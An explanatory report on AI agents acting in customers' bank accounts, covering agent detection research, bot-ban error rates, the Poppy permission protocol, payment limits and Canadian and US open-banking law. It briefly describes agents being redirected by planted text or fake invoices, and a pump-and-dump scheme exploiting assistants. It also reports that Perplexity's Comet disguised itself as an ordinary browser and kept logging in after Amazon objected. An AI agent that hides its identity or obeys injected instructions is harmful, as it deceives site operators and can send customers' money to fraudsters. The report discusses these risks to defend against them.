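Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built a test website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They sent seven agents to it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. They recorded 1,000 sessions by each agent and 546 by the students. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts sessions into groups) on 80 percent of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

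The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses sessions that belong to a group or includes sessions that don't. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone and 0.9994 using behaviour alone. It made no mistakes when it used both.

Fingerprints did worse because they mostly describe the computer. Three of the agents could produce identical fingerprints when they ran on the same machine, and the classifier confused them. On a customer's laptop, an agent's fingerprint might therefore match the customer's.

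Wang and colleagues also tested the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. It caught one of the seven agents, while their own classifier caught all seven. Their classifier had been trained on those same agents, so the comparison favours it. Still, Cloudflare's result suggests that a bank's existing bot protection may not stop Muse.

A bank shouldn't expect near-perfect results from its own version. The classifier was tested only on agents it had been trained on, whereas a bank would face new agents and new versions of old ones. The researchers also warn that future agents may behave more like people. The students all came from one university, so they were probably younger and more used to computers than the average bank client.

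The number of students matters even more, because the classifier's final test included only about 109 sessions by people. It misclassified none of them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7 percent, which would be a serious problem for a bank checking a million logins.

### What a 1 percent error rate does to a ban

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 logins, 10,000 from agents and 990,000 from people. Its detector catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people. These rates are invented but would be respectable for a real system.

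| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

The detector stops 9,500 agents and 9,900 customers. It wrongly flags only 1 percent of customers, but customers outnumber agents 99 to 1, so more than half of its flags are mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent, it would stop nearly 27,000 customers.

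The bank can set the detector to flag fewer people. If it flagged only 0.1 percent of them, 990 customers would have trouble logging in, but it might catch only 60 percent of the agents and let 4,000 through. A bank that announces a total ban has to choose between letting some agents through and locking out some customers.

A gentler response is to ask for extra confirmation, for example by sending a prompt to the bank's app on the customer's phone. A person flagged by mistake can approve the prompt in seconds, but so can a customer who wants to let Muse in. The check works against thieves because the customer also wants to keep them out. To block an agent the customer has invited, the bank has to refuse the session outright, which also blocks people it has flagged by mistake.

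Those mistakes would affect some customers more than others. A customer who relies on a screen reader may navigate a page using only the keyboard. Dictation software can enter a whole line at once, and a password manager fills in a login without any typing. All of these can resemble an agent to a detector that analyses behaviour.

The average false-alarm rate can hide this. Suppose 19,800 of the 990,000 logins by people involve such tools, and the detector flags 30 percent of them. Those logins would produce 5,940 of the 9,900 false alarms, or 60 percent, while making up only 2 percent of logins by people. The same customers would probably have trouble again the next day because they would still be using the same tools.

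A bank could reduce the harm from false alarms by testing its detector with customers who use accessibility tools and by giving anyone it blocks a quick way to reach a person. But some customers may use the agent itself as an accessibility tool. If they can't manage the bank's website without it, even a correct detection locks them out.

### Agents that identify themselves

Detection would matter less if agents identified themselves. Any program can claim to be Muse, so engineers use digital signatures to verify the claim. The agent's maker keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A criminal who copies the agent's name still cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

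Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard that works this way. Wang and colleagues report that bot-detection companies have begun to implement it, but that it is voluntary and some agents do not identify themselves.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), a standard for shopping, proves an agent's identity, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that the payment company Stripe and the online-shop platform Shopify have adopted a Visa protocol. This is probably TAP. The five Canadian banks testing card payments by agents are also working with Visa, but it is unclear whether their tests use TAP.

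A signature from Meta would still not tell a bank which customer Muse is working for or what that customer has allowed.

### How Poppy works

Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks blocked agents. It said instead that it was developing the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, with Sierra, which makes AI customer service software. Poppy covers identity and permission, and uses OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another company.

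If a bank adopted Poppy, a visit by Muse would go roughly like this:

1. Muse reads a file that the bank publishes at a fixed address on its website. The file lists how to sign in, which permissions an agent can request and which APIs or pages it can use. Muse checks that the sign-in service really belongs to the bank.
2. Muse proves its identity with a signature and starts a session as a guest. It could now look up mortgage rates, but not a balance.
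3. When the task needs an account, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses what Muse may do there.
4. The bank gives Muse a token for those permissions. Muse can use it to request data through an API or to browse the bank's web pages, and the bank applies the same permissions on every page.
5. Muse keeps this access until the customer or the bank revokes it.

The fourth step is the biggest change from a password login because the bank would know it was serving an agent, even on pages made for people. It could then show Muse the list of transactions but refuse to open the transfer form.

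Poppy also limits what the bank learns. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes how an agent uses a different ID for the customer at each company, so a bank and an airline couldn't match their records by comparing IDs.

According to the official Personal Agent Protocol website, an agent can also sign in for the user with an email address and password, if the company allows it. A bank would probably refuse this option because the agent would again handle the user's password.

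The October draft of poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) let customers choose only between read-only and write access. That is too crude for a bank account, where paying the usual electricity bill and adding a new payee would both need write access. Version 1.0, which Sierra released on 13 November, lets a company name its own permissions and mark those that allow irreversible changes. A bank could therefore offer separate permissions for reading balances, paying existing payees and adding new ones.

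### Who has adopted it?

Poppy spread quickly among shops. Sierra announced that version 1.0 was on for all Muse users and all Shopify merchants. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean explanation of the release, reports that Muse looks for Poppy first on every site it visits and that more than 100 companies have joined as design partners.

The partner count overstates how much agents can do through Poppy. Besides Shopify, Sierra named Mercury, Turkish Airlines and the lender Synchrony as companies putting it into use. But Synchrony was still exploring how agents might help people find products they could afford, according to PyTorchKR. On 17 November, Mercury and three Shopify stores that PyTorchKR checked were still publishing files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

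Mercury is the most relevant adopter because it offers business and personal banking. Its customers can have an agent check balances, review transactions, sort spending and organize receipts. An agent can also request a transfer, but Mercury sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval rules. None of the large Canadian banks has announced this combination of write access and an internal check for outside agents in online banking.

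Those banks may be waiting to see which standard lasts. PACT, from the AI company Decagon, appeared on the same day as Poppy and addresses the same permission problem. poppy.md predicts that some of the competing protocols will merge or fade, so a bank that chose early could end up maintaining support for a standard that few agents use.

### Limiting what an admitted agent can do

The bank can attach conditions to an agent's token. Suppose a customer lets an agent pay existing payees up to $500 at a time and $1,000 a month, until 31 March. The electricity company, the phone company and a roofer are on the payee list. The table shows how the bank would treat several requests, each made at the start of a new month.

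| Agent's request | Bank's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $120 to the electricity company | Pays | Within the limits |
| $4,000 to the roofer, instead of $400 | Refuses | Over $500 |
| $400 to a stranger named in a fake invoice | Refuses | Not an existing payee |
| Three payments of $450 to the roofer | Pays two, refuses the third | Total would exceed $1,000 |
| $120 to the phone company, instead of the electricity company | Pays | Within the limits, though wrong |

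These rules can't catch an error that looks like a permitted payment, as in the last row. But they limit the loss, because the agent can never spend more than $1,000 in a month.

Limits set too low would stop the agent from paying rent or a large credit card bill, but the customer could approve such payments one at a time.

The customer can give that approval more safely in the bank's app than in Muse's own window. If Muse shows the payment, the bank has to trust that Muse displayed the same payee and amount that it later submitted. A prompt in the bank's app shows the payment the bank is about to make, and an agent fooled by a fake invoice can't change what appears there.

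Charles describes a Poppy extension that ties an approval to one exact version of an action. The company proposes the action, the person approves it, and the agent confirms it. If the amount changed from $400 to $4,000, the approval would no longer apply. But PyTorchKR lists signed approvals and payments bound to an approval among the features still to come. For now, a bank that wants proof of the customer's consent would do better to collect it in its own app.

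People get tired of approving payments, and somebody who has approved 30 correct ones may not read the next one. Asking only about new payees and unusually large amounts would keep the prompts rare enough for customers to take them seriously, but it would let small mistakes through.

When an agent uses a token, the bank can log which agent requested a payment, under which permission, and whether the customer approved it. These records would settle many disputes that a password login leaves open, though not always in the customer's favour. A record that she approved a $4,000 payment is strong evidence against her, even if the agent suggested the wrong amount.

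Revocation would also help in a large breach. If thieves broke into an agent maker's systems, the bank could cancel every token it had issued to that company and warn exactly the customers whose accounts those tokens could access. It can't do either when customers have shared their passwords instead.

A thief might still steal the tokens before the bank acts. According to Charles, Poppy requires each request to include fresh proof that the sender holds the agent's key, so a copied session token is useless by itself. But a thief who controlled the agent maker's machines might be able to use the key too.

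### Scalable Capital and Wealthsimple

Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets outside assistants use its investment platform, but customers must approve every trade and the assistants cannot withdraw money. An assistant misled by planted text can therefore propose a foolish trade, but it can't send the customer's savings to a fraudster.

A fraudster could still profit without withdrawing money from customers' accounts. He could buy shares in a tiny company, plant text that leads many assistants to recommend them, and sell when customers' purchases push up the price. Each customer would have approved the trade, and the orders would look ordinary to the bank. Limits on moving money would not prevent this, so the main defence is the customer's judgment.

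Scalable's chief product officer, Alexander Seipp, told Fortune that AI on the platform "creates a level-playing field" for investors. His claim is about access to information, much of which even a read-only connection would provide.

The Canadian investment company Wealthsimple plans to let clients connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts in early 2027. Potter (2026) reported the plan in *Who decides what an AI agent can do with your money* on 5 November, days after the large banks' blocks became public. The plan shows that Canadian financial firms disagree about whether outside assistants have to be blocked.

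The risk to Wealthsimple's clients will depend on what the assistants are allowed to do. If the assistants can only read, the main danger is to privacy. If they can trade with the client's approval, the plan will resemble Scalable's and be vulnerable to manipulated recommendations in the same way. If they could also withdraw money, they might send it to a stranger, so Wealthsimple would need limits on payees and amounts as well.

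The plan doesn't help a client who wants Muse to pay a bill at RBC. But after it has run for a few months, complaints about connected accounts could give Canadian banks local evidence.

### Which risks remain?

| Risk | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads or exceeds a request | Limits on payees and amounts; approval of payments | Errors within the limits; approvals given without reading |
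| Planted text redirects the agent | Payments only to existing payees; approval in the bank's app | Leaks of data the agent can read; fake invoices that also fool the customer |
| A thief breaks into the agent maker's systems | Tokens instead of passwords; quick revocation | Misuse before the bank revokes the tokens; data already copied |
| A criminal's program passes as an agent | Signed identity; sign-in on the bank's own page | Logins with stolen passwords that avoid the agents' entrance |

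None of these measures determines who pays for a mistake. Neely (2026), a technology adviser in Sydney, argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can determine who gets in, but "does not, by itself, say who answers when the agent gets it wrong". Neely also expects most customers to accept whatever default permissions a company recommends. If so, broad defaults could undo much of the benefit of detailed limits, and a bank worried about losses should start agents with read-only access.

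Banks would still need detectors, because criminals have no reason to identify themselves. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 agent logins in the earlier example moved to an approved entrance. The detector would catch 950 of the remaining 1,000 and still flag 9,900 people. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, so blocking every flagged login would be hard to justify.

If agents had an approved way to connect, the bank would no longer need to detect them at the customer login. It could go back to asking customers to confirm each login on their phones. That doesn't keep agents out today, because customers who want an agent's help will approve its login. They would have much less reason to do that if the agent could connect another way, and a thief with only a stolen password couldn't approve the prompt.

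## Do customers have a legal right to let an agent into their account?

Canadian customers do not yet have a legal right to let an agent into their account, and the right they are due to get will cover only read access. The Consumer-Driven Banking Act, which became law on 26 March 2026, will require large banks to share a customer's data with approved companies when the customer asks. An approved company could be the maker of an AI agent. The government has not yet brought this requirement into force.

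A 2010 US law provides for customers to get their own account data, but in October 2025 a court stopped regulators from enforcing the detailed rule under that law. Neither US nor Canadian open-banking law entitles an agent to log in with a customer's password.

### Which parts of the Canadian law are in force?

As of 28 April, the sections of the *Consumer-Driven Banking Act* (Minister of Justice, 2026) that customers would rely on, such as the duty to share data and the rules on consent, still needed a cabinet order to take effect. The sections already in force mostly let the government build the system. The Minister of Finance can name the banks that must take part and choose the body that sets the technical standard. The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, is the supervisor and can issue guidelines.

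They need regulations, which the government published in draft on 27 June in the *Canada Gazette* (*Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations*, 2026). According to CCUA, the national association of credit unions, the Department of Finance was going to miss its mid-summer 2026 target for finalizing them and hoped to do so in early 2027. The government wants all the regulations in force within a year of final publication, so on that timetable the system would be complete by early 2028.

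After companies are accredited, banks will start sharing data on deposit and payment accounts, then loans, and finally investments. A client could therefore share chequing account data with an app some time before mortgage data.

Choosing a technical standard also caused delay. The obvious candidate was the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), whose standard is the most widely used in North America. On 5 November, *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors* (Brownell, 2026) reported that the government was still hesitating because FDX has American roots and the Act favours a body that is meaningfully Canadian. *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026) reported that the government had chosen FDX anyway by 22 November.

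| Part of the system | Position in early December 2026 | What comes next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The Bank of Canada has its mandate | Guidelines for companies and banks | Minister of Justice; Canada Gazette |
| Technical standard | The government has chosen FDX | Banks and apps adopt it | Sandle |
| Accreditation | Not in force | Starts first, after the final regulations | Canada Gazette |
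| Read access | Not in force | Deposit and payment accounts first | Canada Gazette |
| Write access | Outside the first phase | Consultation; no start date | Canada Gazette |
| Ban on screen scraping | Passed but not in force | Consultation on timing and exceptions | Canada Gazette; Minister of Justice |

### What will customers be able to share?

Under the draft regulations, a customer could direct a bank to share balances, transactions, account terms and personal details, with at least 24 months of history. The bank could not charge for this. It would have to confirm the customer's identity itself, using more than a password, so the agent would never need the customer's login credentials.

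The Act leaves out "derived data", meaning data that a bank has enhanced to make it much more useful or valuable. An agent could get a client's transactions from RBC, but probably not a spending forecast that NOMI calculated from them.

Consent lasts at most 12 months, and the company must describe in advance how it will use the data. That description is hard to write for a general-purpose agent, because it must be broad enough to cover the jobs people give the agent, yet still clear and simple, as the Act requires. For example, if a client let Muse read her transactions to help with a budget and Meta had described only budgeting, Muse could not later use the same data to negotiate her phone bill, and Meta could not use it to choose her advertisements.

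The agent still couldn't pay the phone bill from her account, because the government has left write access, which would allow payments, for a second phase. It promised in its 2025 budget to consult on that phase but has set no date.

### Could Meta become an accredited company?

Companies and other organizations can be accredited under the Act, so Meta could apply but Muse could not. The draft application form has a place for the country of incorporation, which implies that foreign companies are eligible. They would need a place of business in Canada, insurance and a way to handle complaints. They would also have to have an independent expert confirm their security and pay a $2,500 fee.

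None of the draft's accreditation criteria is specific to AI agents. Meta would have to show that it encrypts data and controls access to its systems, but not how often Muse follows planted instructions. A company could therefore pass with an agent that banks consider unreliable. This matters less while access is read-only, but the government would have to revisit the criteria before allowing agents to make payments.

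The Minister of Finance can also block a company on national security grounds. The Canada Gazette draft gives the minister 60 days to decide whether to review an application and 180 days to complete the review. The minister can extend both periods, so an applicant could wait eight months or longer. The review would cover the company's owners and creditors and how it uses personal data, so it could be a bigger obstacle for an agent from a company with ties to a foreign government than for Muse.

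Meta might prefer to leave this to Plaid, which already supplies bank data to Muse in the United States. If Plaid acted only as Meta's service provider, Meta would still need accreditation. It is less clear whether Plaid could obtain accreditation, collect the data in its own name and then pass it to Meta. The Act requires banks to share data with "participating entities", and letting unaccredited companies receive the same data through an accredited one would undermine the purpose of accreditation.

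### Could a bank still refuse?

If Meta were accredited and the duty to share were in force, RBC would have to send a client's chequing data to Muse when she asked, unless an exception applied. RBC also could not impose extra conditions on Meta, such as passing the bank's own test of AI agents.

The draft regulations let a bank refuse to share in three main cases. It may refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that sharing would harm the customer or endanger the security of the system or the bank's own computers, or if the account is blocked or suspended. Each time it refuses, the bank must inform the other company and the Bank of Canada, which can impose penalties of up to $10 million for violations.

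RBC could easily justify a refusal if thieves had just broken into Meta's systems, but refusing every AI agent in advance would be much harder to justify. RBC's warning that agents might act beyond what a client expects is weaker when the agent can't move money. The bank could still argue that a fraudster might trick the agent into revealing a client's transactions, but it would need reasonable grounds to expect harm, and budgeting apps can leak data too.

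Banks asked the government for broader exceptions to let them stop sharing data whenever a potential risk arose. The government declined, saying that broad exceptions would be inconsistent with Canadians' right to data portability, which Parliament added to privacy law in March 2026. That right lets people have a company pass on their data, but only in sectors with a framework for doing so, and banking will be the first such sector.

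RBC could meet all these duties and still keep its October ban, because the Act will require it to send data to an approved company but won't require it to let that company's software use the login page.

### Would the law ban agents that use passwords?

Section 171 of the Act prohibits screen scraping. Nobody may "use an interface or application to gain direct access to the consumer's data" with the consumer's password in order to provide the consumer with a product or service. Muse would probably break this rule if it logged in to a bank's website with a stored password. A company that breaks the rule could be fined up to $5 million. The prohibition is aimed at whoever provides the service, so the customer who typed in the password would probably not be the offender.

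A browser extension is a harder case. If a customer logs in personally and then asks the extension to read the page, the extension uses the customer's session but not the password. A court could decide that the extension still gained access by means of the password, or that only the customer did. The government could also settle the question, because it can write exceptions into the regulations.

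The government has said it will not bring section 171 into force until it has consulted further. It estimates that about nine million Canadians share their banking credentials to use financial services, and an immediate ban would cut off many of them before a replacement existed.

*Two Decades of Laws and Practice Around Screen Scraping* (Liu, 2020) argues that open banking could reduce the demand for screen scraping, depending partly on whether a scheme addresses the practice directly. This is plausible for budgeting apps, which would get the same data by a safer route, but not for customers who want an agent to pay bills from a bank account. Until write access begins, those customers will still have a reason to share their passwords, and if section 171 takes effect first, no such service will be able to pay bills for them lawfully.

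### The US right to data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires a company to give consumers, on request, the information it holds about their account. This includes transactions, costs and charges, and must be in an electronic form that consumers can use, according to the text quoted by CBA, the US retail banks' association. DWT (2017), a law firm, lists the exceptions, among them confidential commercial information and information that a bank collects to prevent fraud. Like the Canadian Act, section 1033 covers information and does not give anyone the right to make a payment.

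Dodd-Frank defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. The word "agent" here does not by itself cover AI agents, because in law an agent has to be a person or organization, as under Regulation E. Meta could be a customer's agent in this sense if the customer authorized it and the courts read the definition broadly enough to include a company that wants the data for its own product.

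The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for section 1033, read it broadly in its final rule of October 2024. A company could collect data as an "authorized third party" if the customer gave informed consent and the company limited itself to what the service reasonably needed. The rule had no exception for AI, so Meta could probably have qualified.

Banks also had to build an interface for these companies. A company could not use a customer's password to enter it, according to National Mortgage News' *What the CFPB's open banking rule will do to data privacy, security*. The CFPB warned that once a bank had an interface, the law against unfair and abusive practices might limit screen scraping. Under that approach, a US bank that blocked Muse's password login but gave Meta the data another way would have done roughly what the regulator wanted.

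Forcht Bank, a Kentucky lender, and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule. They argued that Congress had meant only representatives who owe the consumer a duty, such as trustees, and not any company with the consumer's consent. Under new leadership, the CFPB agreed that the rule was unlawful and then decided to rewrite it. On 29 October 2025, Judge Danny Reeves barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite. The 2024 rule therefore shows how a regulator might treat agents, but a customer could not count on a bank to follow it.

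Data sharing in the United States did not depend on the rule. The CFPB estimated that at least 100 million consumers had already authorized other companies to access their accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFPB Proposes New Regulation on Consumer Data Rights*. Banks and aggregators arranged much of this access through contracts, in which a large bank can set terms.

### Paying for the data

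JPMorgan used that freedom in July 2025, when it told aggregators it would start charging them for customer data. It reached an agreement with Plaid in September, and by November it had deals with the aggregators that sent more than 95 percent of the data requests it received. The parties did not publish the prices. The 2024 rule would have prohibited such fees, and section 77 of the Canadian Act will prohibit them.

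JPMorgan argued that aggregators burdened its systems with requests that no customer had made. In an internal memo reported by CNBC, the bank counted 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and attributed only 13 percent to customer actions. Agents could increase this traffic, since one that checks a balance every hour makes about 720 requests a month, compared with 30 for a customer who checks once a day.

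Those requests do cost the bank something, but a fee can also protect it from competition. If an agent's maker has to pay every time the agent looks at an account, the maker may have it check less often, charge users more or drop the feature. Fintech trade groups, including the Financial Technology Association, made a similar argument against the fees in 2025 and asked President Trump to intervene. JPMorgan does let customers use open banking, but it can decide how much competitors pay for that access.

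### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon complained that Comet logged in to customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and kept doing so after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and needs only the user's permission.

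On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that Comet had users' permission but not Amazon's, and that this could violate federal and California laws on computer access. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit appeals court put her order on hold while it considered Perplexity's challenge. Neither ruling was a final decision in the case.

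The same appeals court had decided a similar dispute in 2016. Power Ventures, a website that gathered people's social media contacts in one place, entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The court ruled for Facebook, reasoning by analogy that someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box needs both the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building.

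This reasoning favours banks. The U.S. federal law in both cases, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers banks' computers, and a bank has stronger security reasons than a shop for controlling who logs in. A bank would have the strongest case if it had told the agent's maker directly to stay out, as Facebook and Amazon did. A general announcement to customers might not be enough.

Perplexity's argument is somewhat stronger against a bank, because Section 1033 gives customers a right to their account information, while Amazon's shoppers have no equivalent federal right to their order history. But a bank that provides the information through an API can reply that it has respected that right without letting the agent into its website.

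American rulings do not bind Canadian courts. Canada's Criminal Code prohibits unauthorized use of a computer only when someone acts "fraudulently and without colour of right", meaning without an honest belief in a legal right to do it. That would be hard to prove against a company whose user had given its agent access to the account. RBC would more likely rely on its agreement with the client and on its technical block.

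### Are the banks protecting customers or themselves?

The argument that the bans restrict competition starts with the banks' control of client data. Banks that let agents in could lose other business as well as deposits. An agent that can see a client's accounts can point out a cheaper mortgage, and it might belong to a company that wants to sell financial products itself.

Months before RBC's ban, Canada's Department of Finance argued in the Canada Gazette analysis that large established institutions control most financial data and that the lack of a framework has restricted competition. The department estimates that the new system will bring $13.2 billion in benefits over ten years at a cost of $457.7 million, though it calls the benefits illustrative.

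Fintech companies have made the same argument for years, and Brownell describes open banking as a long-standing source of conflict between them and the banks. Steve Boms of FDATA, a trade group for companies that use bank data, discusses competition and consumer choice under the new standard in Sandle (2026, *Q&A*). FDATA's members have a commercial interest because they need the banks' data to run their services.

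Banks answer that sharing passwords is dangerous no matter who benefits. The American Bankers Association's *data access statement for the record* objected that screen scraping gives technology companies "unfettered access" to customers' most sensitive data. That statement was about data aggregators, so the banks did not invent this argument to keep out Muse. The Department of Finance also calls screen scraping insecure and warns that it can leave customers without recourse after a data leak.

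One way to test the two explanations is to see whether a bank lets customers share data through an API, which is safer than giving an agent their password. A bank that cared only about security would refuse the password but allow the API, while one that wanted to keep its data from competitors would obstruct both. TD, National Bank, JPMorgan and Citi all offer API access, although JPMorgan charges for it and Citi chooses the providers. RBC, BMO and CIBC have not made clear whether an agent may use an API.

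TD's US arrangement with Akoya, which PYMNTS reported in October, is safer than sharing passwords. But it also gives banks some control over the companies that depend on it, because Fidelity and a group of large US banks took ownership of Akoya in 2020.

The banks' own assistants compete with the agents the banks bar. NOMI helps RBC clients budget and save, which is much of what Muse's finance feature does. JPMorgan's Smart Cash moves money only between a customer's JPMorgan accounts, while an outside agent could move it to another bank. Even after the Canadian law takes full effect, NOMI will be able to use derived data that RBC doesn't have to share. But Schwab offers its own assistant and still lets some clients connect an outside model, so having its own product doesn't always lead a firm to exclude competitors.

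Global News' *Open banking a risk, and opportunity for big banks* reports that experts think the banks could gain from open banking as well as lose. Participating companies can receive data as well as provide it, so an RBC client could have RBC collect her TD transactions, and NOMI might then advise her on both accounts. A bank that expected to win customers this way would have less reason to resist sharing data.

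Security alone would give the banks enough reason to refuse password logins, even if Muse posed no threat to their business. There is better evidence of a commercial motive where a bank restricts the safer route, by charging fees or choosing which providers to approve. The Canadian banks have asked for broad exceptions, which would let them react quickly to a breach but also let them cut off a competitor on a thin pretext. That risk is why the duty to report each refusal to the Bank of Canada matters.

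### What the Canadian government did next

The federal budget of 5 November came nine days after RBC announced its ban. It had no new details on the next steps for open banking, Brownell reports, but the government proposed adding competition to the banking regulator's mandate. Until then, the regulator had treated AI agents mainly as a safety matter. The wider mandate would give it a reason to ask whether a restriction also keeps customers from switching banks.

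The government also plans to extend data sharing to telecommunications and transportation once Parliament has passed a privacy bill introduced in June. An agent could then use a customer's actual usage data to compare phone plans. The choice of FDX later in November removed one obstacle to read access to bank accounts, but it did not require RBC to let an agent in. Wealthsimple may connect ChatGPT and Claude to its clients' accounts before the law requires any bank to share data with them.
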